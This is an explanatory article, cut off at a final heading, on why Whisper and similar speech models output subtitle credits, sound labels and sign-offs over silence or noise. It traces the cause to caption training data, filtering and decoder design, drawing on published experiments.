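# Why speech models write captions for sounds and silence, and how to stop them

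## Captions, sound labels and the models trained on them

Automatic speech recognition turns recorded speech into written text. Speech translation also changes the language, for example from Spanish audio to English text. Developers have trained many of these systems on audio and video from the web because so much of it comes with captions, the timed text that appears on screen while a video plays. Besides spoken words, captions also contain descriptions of noises and music, speakers' names, translator credits and thanks to the viewer for watching. A model trained on captions may write similar text when its input is silence or noise. Text that corresponds to no speech in the input is invented, and researchers call it hallucination.

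A well-known case involves Whisper, a speech recognition and translation model that OpenAI released in 2022. A user reported on the model's GitHub page that complete silence always produced the same line of Arabic, which means "Translation by Nancy Qunqar". Healy's blog post *The Sound of Silence* collects some of the replies. In German, one person got a subtitling credit for the broadcaster ZDF, dated 2017, and another got "Vielen Dank" (thank you very much). Romanian transcripts ended with a reminder to like and subscribe.

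One commenter on GitHub blamed YouTube subtitles. He argued that subtitlers often put a copyright notice at the end of their file, where the video often has only music, applause or silence, so Whisper learned to connect the two. Healy finds this convincing, but it is still a guess based on Whisper's outputs. OpenAI released the models and the code for running them but not the training data, so nobody in the thread could check what audio accompanied the Arabic credit.

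A laboratory test supports the same conclusion. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran one version of Whisper on 301,317 audio files with no speech. They took most of the files from public sound collections, excluding anything tagged as speech, singing or music, and added artificial noise and silence. The outputs included "thanks for watching", "hello everyone welcome to my channel" and "subtitles by the amara org community" (Amara is a website for subtitling videos). Barański and colleagues attribute these phrases largely to training on video transcriptions, and it is hard to think of another source for the wording.

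### Captions, subtitles and transcripts

A verbatim transcript gives only the words people spoke, which is what most users of a speech recogniser want. Captions for deaf viewers have to stand in for the soundtrack, and the soundtrack of a film or a chat show is only partly speech. The FCC (2014), the US communications regulator, describes closed captioning (captions that viewers can switch on and off) as a display of a programme's audio content in printed words. It adds that captions generally identify speakers, sound effects, music and audience reaction as well as giving the dialogue.

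US law requires this for television. The captioning rule, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), says captions must convey the sound of a programme to deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers as fully as the audio track conveys it to everyone else. Captioners must therefore supply "nonverbal information that is not observable", and the rule lists the same four things as the regulator's description. For example, viewers who cannot hear need a caption for laughter from an off-camera audience, but not for a door they can see slamming.

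British broadcasters call these captions subtitles, which can confuse readers used to American usage. *Guidelines on Providing TV and On Demand Access Services*, from the UK regulator Ofcom, defines subtitling as on-screen text that represents "speech and sound effects". Ofcom distinguishes subtitles for deaf people from translation subtitles, which are for viewers who can hear the soundtrack but don't know the language. Only subtitles for deaf people need to describe sound effects, the presence and mood of music, and tone of voice, and Ofcom wants these descriptions to be specific. Netflix's style guide for US English makes the same distinction, with one part on subtitles for the deaf and hard of hearing, which are in the language of the programme, and another on English subtitles for programmes in other languages.

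Even the captions for speech may differ from the words on the soundtrack. Ofcom allows subtitlers to drop filler words and to paraphrase very fast dialogue. Netflix limits adult programmes to 20 characters per second, and its subtitlers shorten dialogue that would exceed that limit. Translators at Netflix often work from a template, which is an edited subtitle file in the original language. Netflix's *Subtitle Template Timed Text Style Guide* says the company does not expect templates to be verbatim.

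When a model is trained on captions, their timing matters as much as their content. The US rule requires each caption to appear when the corresponding speech or sound begins and disappear when it ends, and requires captioning to cover the whole programme. Stretches without speech therefore get their own captions, timed to the audio in them. Ofcom's *Guidelines on the Provision of Television Access Services* (2021), since replaced, went further and asked for an explanatory caption wherever there was a long pause in speech. Netflix has its subtitlers caption silence when it matters to the plot, such as when music stops abruptly. Captioners who follow these instructions pair non-speech audio with written words, which later causes trouble in models trained on the captions.

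These standards cover television and professional streaming. Most people who upload their own videos follow no standard, and they either write captions however they like or use software to generate them. Captions gathered from the web therefore come from a mixture of professionals, volunteers, software and uploaders with their own habits.

### What caption files contain besides speech

The table below lists the main kinds of text that nobody spoke but that appear in caption files. Several examples come from Netflix, the University of St Andrews' *Caption and transcript standards* and DCMP's *Captioning Key*, the manual of an American programme that provides captioned educational video. The positions in the last column come from the guides where they give one, and otherwise from how videos are usually laid out.

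| Kind of text | Example | Who adds it | Where it tends to sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound label | [horse neighs], [ALARM SOUNDS] | Captioner | At the moment of the sound, often in a gap between lines of speech |
| Spelled-out sound | woof, woof | Captioner | Directly under a sound label |
| Music note or music label | ♪, [menacing electronic music plays] | Captioner | Title sequences, scene changes, closing music |
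| Lyrics | ♪ Old MacDonald had a farm ♪ | Captioner | Over singing |
| Speaker name | [Kimmy], [man 1], [narrator] | Captioner | Before the words of someone the viewer cannot identify by sight |
| Language note | [speaking Spanish], (speaking foreign language) | Captioner | Over speech in a second language |
| Subtitle credit | Subtitles by the Amara.org community | Translator, volunteer group or broadcaster | At the end of the file, over closing music or silence |
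| Sign-off or request | Thanks for watching; like and subscribe | Uploader or subtitler | Last seconds of the video |
| Automatic sound tag | [Music], [Applause] | Captioning software | Wherever the software detects such a sound |

A sound label is any caption text that describes a sound. Labels usually appear in square brackets, but the guides differ on format. St Andrews sets its labels in capitals, and Netflix uses lower case. Netflix puts a musical note at the start and end of lyrics, St Andrews uses a hash mark, and Ofcom accepts both symbols. DCMP lets captioners follow a bracketed label with an imitation of the sound on a separate line, outside the brackets, such as "[dog barking]" followed by "woof". Barański and colleagues found that "meow" was among Whisper's common outputs for non-speech clips, and that the model produced "bark" and "woof" in response to animal noises. These words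 may come from captions in the DCMP style, though "meow" could also come from cartoons and children's videos in which someone says it aloud.

Lyrics are a borderline case because a human voice produces the words. Whether a transcript should include them depends on its purpose, and a developer has to decide this before counting errors. Language notes such as "[speaking foreign language]" raise a different problem, because the captioner heard real speech and described it instead of transcribing the words. Netflix forbids this phrase and tells its subtitlers to find out which language is being spoken, which suggests that some captioners do use it.

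Subtitle credits and sign-offs are both caption boilerplate, text tied to neither speech nor sound. Credits have the most predictable position of anything in the table. Netflix's *Timed Text Style Guide* requires the translator's credit to be the last event in the subtitle file, after the programme itself has ended, in the language of the subtitles and on screen for up to five seconds. Netflix allows credits only for individual translators, not companies. The ZDF line from the GitHub thread credits a broadcaster, so credits like it follow some other house style, but both kinds appear while nobody is talking.

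Sign-offs are harder to classify. Many video makers say "thanks for watching" before the closing music, so a caption with those words is a correct transcript. Others type the phrase into the last caption without saying it, and the two cases can only be distinguished by checking the audio. If Whisper outputs a subtitle credit over silence, the source is almost certainly captions that nobody read aloud, but "thanks for watching" over silence could also come from accurate captions whose timing was off by a few seconds.

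Software adds the last kind of sound label. YouTube's automatic captions, for example, include tags such as [Music] and [Applause] alongside the recognised speech. Nobody has checked these tags against the audio. A model trained on them learns to label sounds as that software does, including its mistakes.

### How a model learns from captioned audio

Speech recognition datasets used to be small because people had to check them. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, the paper that introduced Whisper, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) put a typical academic dataset at about 1,000 hours. An earlier project that merged seven existing datasets reached 5,140 hours. For Whisper, they collected 680,000 hours of internet audio that came with transcripts. Of these, 117,000 hours were in 96 languages other than English, and 125,000 paired foreign speech with English text.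 That leaves about 438,000 hours of English speech with English captions.

Weak supervision means training on labels as found, without checking each one against the audio. A model trained this way on hundreds of thousands of hours, with varied rooms, accents and microphones, handles new recordings better than one trained on a few thousand hours of carefully read speech, even if many of its labels are poor. Radford and colleagues filtered Whisper's training data with automatic rules and inspected some of the worst sources by hand, where they still found partial transcripts, captions out of step with the audio, and machine-made captions that the rules had missed. They also trained on the raw text of the transcripts with little standardisation, which let Whisper produce natural punctuation and capitals but did not by itself remove brackets, credits or musical notes.

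Training begins with cutting each recording into 30-second segments. The caption text for each segment becomes the target, the text the model should produce for that audio. Suppose the last segment of a cooking video has eleven seconds of talk and nineteen seconds of theme music, and the captions contain the talk, then "[upbeat music]", then "Subtitles by Anna". If the file passes the filters, the target includes all three.

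Whisper has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns audio into internal representations, long lists of numbers that summarise the sound. Its input is a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each of 80 frequency bands, measured every 10 milliseconds, so a 30-second segment gives 3,000 readings. The encoder condenses these to 1,500 positions, one for every 20 milliseconds, whether the audio contains speech, rain or silence.

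The decoder writes the text as a series of tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a control symbol. Control symbols at the start of the output specify the language and whether the task is transcription or translation, and one special token means that the segment contains no speech. At each step the decoder uses the encoder's representations and the tokens already written to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. During training, some segments also come with the preceding transcript text, so that the decoder can use earlier sentences to resolve unclear audio. Because the decoder predicts text from text as well as from sound, Radford and colleagues call it an "audio-conditional language model".

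Training then compares the probabilities with the target. If the target consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the standard measure of error for one segment is

loss = −[log P(y₁ | audio) + log P(y₂ | audio, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | audio, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where P(y₂ | audio, y₁) is the probability that the decoder gave to the second token when it had the audio and the first token to go on. A token that got a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss (with natural logarithms), and one that got 0.01 adds about 4.6. After each batch of 256 segments, the training program adjusts the model's parameters slightly to bring the loss down, which makes the tokens of the captions more probable the next time similar audio comes up. Whisper went through roughly a million such adjustments. The released models range from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters.

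The formula has no term for whether anyone spoke. In the cooking video, "Subtitles" and "Anna" count as much as any word the cook said, and the loss falls if the model learns to predict a credit during closing music. Whisper's format strengthens this link between credits and music when training includes timestamps. Each caption then sits between tokens for its start and end times, so the target places the credit within a particular few seconds of music.

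After training, the model has no caption to compare its output with. It receives 30 seconds of audio, and the decoder produces tokens until it reaches one that marks the end of the transcript. In the simplest setting, the decoder takes the most probable token each time, so if the most likely continuation after a stretch of music is a credit, it writes a credit.

While developing Whisper, Radford and colleagues found that early versions wrote plausible but almost always incorrect names for the people speaking. Many transcripts in the training data included the speaker's name, which trained the model to predict one, although 30 seconds of audio rarely reveal who is talking. The team briefly trained the model further on transcripts without speaker names, and the behaviour stopped. This is better evidence that a caption habit passed from the training data into the output than the GitHub thread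 offers for credits, because the developers could inspect the data and saw the output change when they changed it.

### Invented text and misheard speech

If a dog barks in a ten-second clip and nobody speaks, the correct transcript is empty. "[dog barking]" would be an accurate caption, but it is wrong as a transcript because it contains words that no one said. Those words will turn up in a search index, a word count or the input of a translation program.

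For the same clip, the model might return "[applause]". This is wrong both for deaf viewers and for someone who wants a transcript, because the clip contains no applause. Even a short label for an absent sound can mislead. A false "[laughter]" in an interview transcript changes how a reader interprets the remark before it, and the reader has no reason to doubt the label because human transcribers also write "[laughter]".

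The model might also return "Subtitles by the Amara.org community". Such boilerplate doesn't describe the audio, correctly or incorrectly. A credit is easy to spot in a transcript because it doesn't belong there. "Thank you", which Barański and colleagues also got from clips without speech, is much harder to spot because people say it so often.

Published hallucination figures often combine these outputs. Barański and colleagues counted any output that still contained letters or numbers after they normalised the text, so a "meow" for a cat and a "meow" for a drill would both count as hallucinations. That rule is sensible for a transcription system, but it means the total can't be used to tell how often the model described a sound correctly.

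Mishearing is a different fault. It needs real speech, and the output sounds similar to that speech. In an example from Barański and colleagues, "the sky" becomes "this guy". Frieske and Shi (2024) compare the two faults in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, using models they trained on audiobooks. In their example of a phonetic error, "millimeter roughly one twenty fifth of an inch" became "miller made her roughly one twenty fifths of an inch". Half of that sentence is wrong by word count, but a reader can work out what the speaker said by reading it aloud. In their example of a hallucination, a remark that Captain Lake did not look like a London dandy became several lines of dialogue about someone called Annabel and her Aunt Rachel. That text is fluent but unrelated to the audio in sound or meaning.

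Frieske and Shi use that contrast to define a hallucination as fluent, coherent output that is unrelated in meaning to what the speaker said. They compare the output with the correct transcript using cosine similarity, a score of how close two texts are in meaning, and check its fluency with a language model. Phonetic errors keep a fairly high similarity score, while hallucinations get a low one. The method needs a correct transcript that contains words, and someone has to choose the cutoff for a low score. Barański and colleagues agree with the idea behind the definition but find the connection in meaning hard to estimate in practice, so they used clips without speech, where there is nothing to mishear and any words in the output are invented.

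The two papers disagree about how to classify looping, in which the model repeats the same phrase many times. For example, Whisper can turn a mention of New York City into "New York City City of New York City of New York". Frieske and Shi call this oscillation and treat it as separate from hallucination, because the output often still contains much of what the speaker said. Barański and colleagues count it as a type of hallucination. Their position is easier to defend for non-speech audio, where the model invented the phrase it repeats.

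Language notes don't fit neatly into any of these categories. If a witness answers in Spanish and the model writes "[speaking Spanish]", the note accurately describes real speech, but the transcript is missing the answer. A later step can delete a label for a barking dog without losing any speech, but deleting the language note leaves a gap where the witness's answer should be.

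## How caption labels become output when nobody speaks

A web video might end with thirty seconds of theme music and no speech. The caption there might be "[Music]", "thanks for watching", a subtitle credit or nothing at all. Whether a model later writes text over similar music depends on which of these segments get past the filters, what target each one receives and how many empty ones stay in the training data. Radford and colleagues described most of these steps for Whisper, so we can follow the segment through them, with a few gaps.

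### From closing music to a training target

Radford and colleagues wrote rules for the pipeline to find and drop captions produced by other speech recognisers. The rules look for text without commas, or entirely in capitals or lower case, which older recognisers often produce. They probably caught many of the automatic captions in which software inserts [Music] and [Applause]. But a file that a person typed with ordinary punctuation would pass, along with any [Music] label between lines of dialogue.

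A second check uses one program to identify the language of the audio and another to identify the language of the text. If the languages differ, the pair is not used as transcription data, but it becomes translation data if the text is English. A German credit at the end of a German talk show passes because the languages match. The paper describes this check before describing how the recordings were cut, so the check probably ran on whole files, where half a minute of music makes little difference.

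The team also removed transcripts that closely resembled others. The paper seems to imply that this step compared whole files. If so, it would remove copies of the same video but keep a credit that appears at the end of thousands of different programmes.

The team then cut the audio into 30-second segments. After training a first model, they ranked the data sources by error rate and size and inspected the worst. A source with forty minutes of accurate captions and a credit at the end would have a low error rate, so they probably wouldn't have inspected it. None of these filters checks for text that nobody spoke.

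Whisper's training data includes segments without speech, but at a reduced rate that the paper does not specify. For these segments, the model is trained to predict a no-speech token in place of the usual language token.

The paper does not say how the team decided that a segment had no speech. They may have used the simplest method, which is to check whether any caption text falls within the thirty seconds. Whisper's behaviour makes this plausible, because a detector that worked from the audio would have marked most closing music as non-speech, and the credits there would have had little chance of becoming targets.

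If the guess is right, one [Music] caption makes two training targets wrong. It adds a word that nobody spoke to the text target, and it replaces the no-speech token with a language token, as if someone had talked. The same method would make the opposite error on partly captioned videos, which Radford and colleagues found in large numbers. Speech without a caption would count as silence, and the model would learn to skip it.

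### How dropping empty segments changes the odds

Training fits the probability of a text given the audio. Suppose a large group of segments sound so alike that the model cannot distinguish them, and that text i is the target for a share qᵢ of the group. If the model gives text i the probability pᵢ, its average loss on the group is

average loss = −(q₁ log p₁ + q₂ log p₂ + …)

which is smallest when every pᵢ equals qᵢ. A model that fits the group perfectly therefore reproduces the proportions in the training data, whatever caused them.

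In an invented example, developers have 1,000 segments of closing music in which nobody speaks. Of these, 600 have no caption, 250 are captioned "thanks for watching", 100 are captioned "[Music]" and 50 have some other caption. The developers keep every captioned segment but only one in ten of the uncaptioned ones, which leaves 460.

| Target | Share of the original 1,000 | Share of the 460 kept | Share of the 400 with a language token |
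|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 60% | 13% | 0% |
| "thanks for watching" | 25% | 54% | 62.5% |
| [Music] | 10% | 22% | 25% |
| Something else | 5% | 11% | 12.5% |

The reduction changes the most probable transcript for closing music from an empty one, which is correct, to "thanks for watching", even though nobody added or altered a caption. This happens when the developers keep fewer than 250 of the 600 empty segments, or about 42%. Training moves the model towards the new proportions because matching them gives an average loss of 1.17 on the reduced data, while keeping the original proportions gives 1.65.

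The last column depends on Whisper's output format. If every empty segment gets a no-speech token instead of a language token, text nearly always follows a language token in the training data. Transcription software usually supplies a language token at run time, either from the user's settings or by picking the most probable language. The decoder then continues from that token, after which it saw almost no examples of stopping immediately in training. This is an inference from the format, but it fits a result in Zolkepli's *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), where three OpenAI models returned something for all 1,810 clips of room tone, music and other non-speech audio, though sometimes only a full stop. When Zolkepli later retrained Whisper to stay silent, he gave blank clips an empty transcript after the language token, a kind of example the original format seems to lack.

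Whisper's own check for silence may not catch the error either. For long recordings, Radford and colleagues treated a segment as silent only if the no-speech probability was above 0.6 and the text's average log probability was below −1, because the no-speech probability alone was unreliable. In the example, the no-speech probability is only 0.13. If the first token of "thanks for watching" has a probability of 0.54 and the next three, including the end marker, have 0.95 each, the average log probability is about −0.19, so neither condition is met and Whisper keeps the sign-off.

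Real segments differ more than these do, and a model can learn that one channel's theme tune comes with a credit and another's doesn't. The example also combines two possible faults in the data, too many captions over music and too few empty examples. *Swedish Whispers; Leveraging a Massive Speech Corpus for Swedish Speech Recognition* (2025) suggests the shortage of empty examples as one hypothesis for why Whisper invents text, and the project added 100 hours of non-speech audio with no transcript to its training data. In the example, keeping more than 250 empty segments would make silence the most probable output again. With only 60 empty segments, the developers would have to discard more than 190 of the 250 segments with sign-offs and more than 40 of the 100 with "[Music]" to get the same result. But a shortage of empty examples cannot explain why the invented text is so often a thank-you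 for watching.

Early versions of Whisper also guessed speakers' names, and Radford and colleagues removed this behavior by briefly fine-tuning on transcripts without speaker names. They don't report how often the models guessed names before and after, and they don't mention doing the same for credits or sound labels. The released models still write credits, so the transcripts used for fine-tuning probably still contained them.

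### What the encoder keeps about background sound

This can happen only because the encoder keeps some information about sounds other than speech. Without it, the decoder could not connect closing music with credits. Many engineers have assumed that a recogniser copes with noise by learning to ignore it, and some design their training methods to make it do so.

The assumption was wrong for Whisper. In *Whisper-AT*, Gong, Khurana and colleagues (2023) froze the parameters of the large model and ran it on ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 five-second recordings of everyday sounds in 50 classes. They then trained a linear classifier to name the class from the encoder's representations. Using only the last layer, the classifier was right 87.0% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. Using all layers, it reached 90.2%, against 82.2% for HuBERT X-Large and 78.5% for wav2vec2-Large-Robust, two other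 speech models. Whisper kept information about background sounds through its last layer, while the other models carried less of it in their deeper layers.

Gong and colleagues also mixed the sounds with speech and measured how much each class increased the word error rate. Whisper's error rate tended to increase least for the sounds that the classifier could identify. They conclude that Whisper represents the type of noise and then uses that information to transcribe the speech. This is plausible, since information about a running drill could help the model distinguish the drill from a consonant.

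A classifier can show that the encoder retains information about sounds, but not that the decoder uses it. The "bark" and "woof" that Barański and colleagues got from animal noises are better evidence of use, because the text matched the type of sound. We also don't know why Whisper retains so much of this information. Gong and colleagues point out that it was trained only on transcripts, without sound labels. But a caption such as "[dog barking]" is a sound label, and training on thousands of them could have led the encoder to keep barking distinct from rain. The encoder may also retain this information because it helps with transcribing noisy speech, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

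### Experiments with mismatched training pairs

Without access to Whisper's training data, outsiders can't remove the credits and retrain the model. They can instead add bad audio-text pairs to clean data, train a model on the mix, and see what it outputs.

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, did this with text translation. They started with 160,000 pairs of German and English sentences and added 21,000 pairs of unrelated sentences. In one version, they paired each of 21 target sentences with 1,000 unrelated source sentences. Subtitle credits similarly attach one text to thousands of different recordings.

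They tested the resulting models on 21 source sentences and judged the translations by hand. The German-to-English model trained with the repeated targets invented translations for nine of the 21 sentences, and eight of those were exact copies of a sentence from the training data. For example, it translated a remark about an unpleasant situation as a footballer's comment about victory, although that German sentence was not in its training data. The model trained without added pairs invented none. From English to German, only two of the 21 translations were invented, both copies, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

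Other mismatches caused different errors. When Raunak and colleagues paired every added source sentence with a different unrelated target, the German-to-English model invented seven translations, none of them copied. When they attached many different targets to the same few source sentences, it looped on 16 of the 21. The standard translation score on ordinary test sentences barely changed in any of these cases. The repeated targets lowered it from 33.65 to 33.26, a drop few developers would investigate.

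Frieske and Shi applied the method to speech recognition. They added 10,000 mismatched pairs to about 104,000 audiobook clips and trained a separate model for each type of mismatch. Attaching the same transcripts to many different clips did by far the most harm. It raised the word error rate on the clearer test recordings from 7.27% to 16.78%, and most of the errors were copies of the repeated transcripts. Hallucinations made up about 8% of that model's test output, compared with 1–2% for models trained on the other mismatches.

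These experiments show that a recogniser can copy frequent but irrelevant text from its training data into its output. Whisper's situation is different because the experiments paired the added transcripts with random speech, so nothing in the audio indicated when to output them, whereas credits mostly accompany music or silence. A model can learn that connection and still transcribe speech well, which may be why Whisper has a low word error rate on speech but invents so much text for non-speech audio.

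Invented text can also spread to models that never trained on captions directly. Developers often train a smaller model on a larger one's output, which is called distillation. Raunak and colleagues estimated the number of invented translations in data made this way. Their original sentence pairs contained about 41, the output of the model trained on clean data contained 120, and the output of the model trained on repeated targets contained 688. Speech recognition relies heavily on such machine-made data. Whisper large-v3 trained on 1 million hours of labelled audio and 4 million hours with machine-made labels, according to *OWSM-CTC* (Peng, Shakeel and colleagues, 2024).

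Zolkepli argues that filtering does not fully solve this problem. The makers of distilled models usually delete text that Whisper invented before training, so the smaller model learns from Whisper's transcripts of speech but is never trained on clips, such as music, whose correct transcript is empty. Nothing in its training corrects what Whisper does when nobody speaks. The argument is reasonable, but Zolkepli's comparison of five models leaves out the distilled models he names, Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper, so his figures don't show how much of Whisper's tendency to invent text they inherit.

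### Decoder design and decoding settings

Some researchers blame the decoder more than the captions. According to Zolkepli, when the audio gives little evidence of words, the decoder falls back on its prior, the text that is likely regardless of the audio. It writes fluent sentences because it was trained to write them. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) supports a role for the decoder, since disabling a few of its components greatly reduced invented text.

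In Whisper, the prior comes from captions. The decoder may fall back on the same common text every time, or it may have learned particular texts for particular sounds. If it falls back on the same text, a drill, a siren and a theme tune should all produce much the same output; otherwise, the output should vary with the sound.

There is evidence for both. Wang and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 city sounds in ten classes, each up to four seconds long. The model wrote "so" for 55.2% of the clips. Those clips must include several quite different sounds, so the word looks like a general fallback. It isn't typical of subtitles either, although captions do include it when people begin a sentence with it, as they often do. The barks and woofs are evidence for the other explanation. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*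 (2026) sorts the outputs that Barański and colleagues found into repeated acknowledgements, subtitle-style phrases, fillers, applause markers and imitations of animals. Sound labels and credits could account for the subtitle phrases, applause and animals, but fillers and acknowledgements are just as common in accurate captions of speech.

One way to test the decoder's role is to try a model without one. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) produces text directly from the encoder. For each short stretch of audio, the model gives a probability to every token and to a "blank", meaning that no new token belongs there. In the simplest method, a program takes the most probable choice for each stretch, merges neighbouring repeats and deletes the blanks. For example, blank, c, c, a, blank, t, t, blank becomes "cat", and eight blanks become an empty transcript.

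The probability of a whole text is the sum over all the paths that reduce to it:

P(text | audio) = Σ over paths [P(a₁ | audio) × P(a₂ | audio) × … × P(a_T | audio)]

Here a₁ to a_T are the choices for the T stretches of audio. Each factor depends only on the audio, so in a basic CTC model, choosing one word does not make the next word any more likely. In Whisper, however, once the decoder has written "Subtitles", the word "by" becomes very likely even if the audio contains only music.

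Wang and colleagues compared the two designs on UrbanSound8K. Whisper large-v3 returned text for 99.97% of the clips, and NVIDIA's Conformer-CTC-Large returned text for 13.52%. The two models also had different training data, so the lower rate could come from CTC, from cleaner data or from both. Radford and colleagues describe two NVIDIA recognisers as trained on a mixture of existing speech datasets, which would contain far fewer raw web captions than Whisper's collection. Conformer-CTC-Large still returned text for over 1,100 clips, so removing the decoder does not guarantee an empty transcript.

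A fairer comparison would use the same training data. Peng and colleagues came close with OWSM, an open project that reproduces Whisper's approach with public data. They trained a CTC model on the same 180,000 hours as an existing encoder-decoder model. Both models have about 1 billion parameters. They ran the two models and Whisper on random noise of three lengths.

| Model | Design | 5 seconds | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
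|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | Encoder and decoder | Fjell | Fusilet | Rekordverk |
| OWSM v3.1 | Encoder and decoder | thank you | thank you | (Applause) |
| OWSM-CTC | CTC | nothing | ( | |

With the same training data, the model with a decoder wrote words and the CTC model wrote at most a pair of brackets. Three inputs are too few to estimate a rate. The brackets might be the remains of a sound label, although Peng and colleagues treat them as meaningless punctuation. If the training captions contain many different labels in round brackets, the brackets are more predictable than any one word between them, and a CTC model can output them without completing the label. If so, the CTC model learned from the sound labels too, but its design stopped it from writing them in full.

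Whisper's outputs in that test don't look like caption boilerplate. "Fjell" is Norwegian for mountain, and there is no obvious reason anyone would type it over static. Captions explain many of Whisper's invented outputs, but we shouldn't assume they explain every odd word.

The evidence on looping points more clearly to the decoder. Peng and colleagues searched 286,000 translation outputs for short strings of characters repeated at least five times in a row. The OWSM model with a decoder had 2,448 such failures and the CTC model had three. Decoding with beam search, which keeps several partial transcripts and picks the best at the end, reduced the 2,448 failures to 630. Radford and colleagues also use beam search in Whisper to reduce looping.

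Settings do much less to prevent invented text over non-speech audio. Barański and colleagues tried different beam sizes and found the fewest hallucinations with a beam size of one, which means taking the most probable token at each step. Another setting, which skips long silences when a hallucination seems likely, helped only slightly. So beam search helps against loops but apparently not against invented text in general. Clip length also affects the hallucination rate, so a fair comparison of settings has to use the same clips.

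Settings can still make an invented caption much worse. The GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us About The Dependence Of The Large Models* prints Whisper's output for an Ethiopian news broadcast from 2011. From about the tenth minute to the thirtieth, the large-v1 model repeated a request to subscribe to "my channel". Whisper can use its text from one 30-second window as context for the next, which would help the request persist. The GDELT Project does not give its settings, so this is only a likely cause. Neither the context setting nor the beam size would explain why the model produced a sentence about a channel in the first place.

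### Tracing a phrase to captions

To help determine whether training captions caused a strange phrase in a transcript, a developer can check whether the phrase is specific to subtitling or web video, whether it changes with the language, whether it occurs in publicly searchable captions, and whether it disappears after retraining without it.

The quickest check is the wording of the phrase. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in four of 16 transcripts of whole conversations. One transcript ended with "Untertitel von" (subtitles by) and a name. People don't end interviews that way, so captions are the obvious source. In another, a woman talked about her mother's death and Whisper added a line about a beloved wife. That line could have come from a film subtitle, but the decoder could equally have been continuing the theme of the conversation.

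The phrase also changes with the language, which is further evidence. The table below lists outputs reported by Healy, Zolkepli, and Barański and colleagues, and in the Swiss German evaluation.

| Output language | Phrase | Meaning | Value as evidence of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | ترجمة نانسي قنقر | Translation by Nancy Qunqar | Strong: names a translator |
| German | Untertitelung des ZDF für funk, 2017 | Subtitling by ZDF for funk, 2017 | Strong: names a broadcaster and a year |
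| German, from Swiss German speech | Untertitel von … | Subtitles by … | Strong: a subtitle credit |
| English | subtitles by the amara org community | (as written) | Strong: names a subtitling website |
| Romanian | nu uitati sa da-ti like si subscribe | Don't forget to like and subscribe | Moderate: a web video phrase that people also say aloud |
| Malay | terima kasih kerana menonton | Thank you for watching | Moderate, for the same reason |
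| Russian | Prodolzhenie sleduet | To be continued | Moderate: typical of serials |
| German | Vielen Dank | Thank you very much | Weak: common in ordinary speech |

The ZDF credit is especially useful evidence that the decoder learned text from specific captions. Learning only that videos end with thanks could explain similar thanks in every language, but not the name of a German broadcaster and the year 2017. Funk is an online service for young people from Germany's public broadcasters, which fits a source in web video.

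To separate captions from other causes, a developer could run the same silent file through Whisper once for each language setting and compare the outputs. The reports in the table suggest what this test would find, but they don't replace it because they come from different people with different audio, some of which contained speech.

An open caption collection can stand in for Whisper's training data. Finding a phrase there is not enough, because any large collection contains "thank you". The developer should compare how often the phrase appears over speech and over non-speech audio. Suppose "thanks for watching" made up 500 of every 100,000 captions over music and five of every 100,000 over speech. It would then be 100 times as common over music, a difference large enough that a model could learn from it.

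Frieske and Shi did a version of this search with their own models. For each invented sentence, they looked up the five training transcripts that shared the most words with it, giving rarer words more weight. Most sentences invented by the model trained with repeated transcripts matched one of those transcripts. When the mismatched transcripts were all different, the matches were poor, and the invented sentences shared at most a name or a term with them. So even a model trained on deliberately corrupted data can hallucinate sentences that aren't copies of its training transcripts.

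Zolkepli compared large-v3's output on 4,421 clips in which a voice activity detector found no speech with his collection of 40,891 invented phrases in 100 languages. Of those outputs, 53.6% matched a phrase in the collection exactly, compared with only about 18–22% on speech clips from the same source. About three quarters of the collection came from an earlier tally of Whisper's output over non-speech audio, so the matches show that Whisper repeats itself. This fits the copying of frequent captions, but the matches can't show that the phrases came from captions.

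The most direct way to test whether a phrase in the training data causes the output is to retrain the model without it. For Whisper, the only published case like this seems to be the removal of speaker names. Raunak and colleagues and Frieske and Shi did the opposite: they added repeated text to the training data and saw it appear in the output. Fine-tuning Whisper on non-speech audio with empty transcripts doesn't show what caused the text, because it trains the model to output nothing regardless of the cause.

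Anyone can now run the full test on OWSM because its training data is public. A researcher could count how often "(Applause)" occurs in the 180,000 hours, delete it, retrain the model and play it the same noise. Peng and colleagues report that training the billion-parameter version with a decoder took 24,600 GPU hours. The 101-million-parameter version took 2,300, so it would be the better place to start, provided it already writes "(Applause)" over noise.

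## What changes when the model translates

A speech translation model learns from recordings in one language paired with text in another. Paying people to make such pairs is expensive, and CoVoST 2, a public collection, has only 861 hours of training speech for translation into English. Subtitled video is far more plentiful because volunteers and studios add English subtitles to films, lectures and interviews in other languages. Radford and colleagues got 125,000 hours of translation data for Whisper from captions on the web.

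The team found these hours by using one program to identify the language of the audio and another to identify the language of the captions, then looking for mismatches. The combination of languages determined what they did with each pair of audio and captions.

| Detected language of the audio | Language of the captions | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | Transcription |
| Spanish | Spanish | Transcription |
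| Spanish | English | Translation into English |
| Spanish | French | None |
| English | French | None |

Whisper translates only into English because its translation examples pair speech in other languages with English text. OpenAI says that about a third of the training audio is not in English, and that training alternated between transcribing this audio in its original language and translating it into English. Spanish speech is paired with Spanish text in some examples and English text in others, and a control token determines which the decoder writes.

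The rule tests only whether the two languages differ. It has no way to test whether the English text translates anything in the audio.

### Sound labels as translations of music and noise

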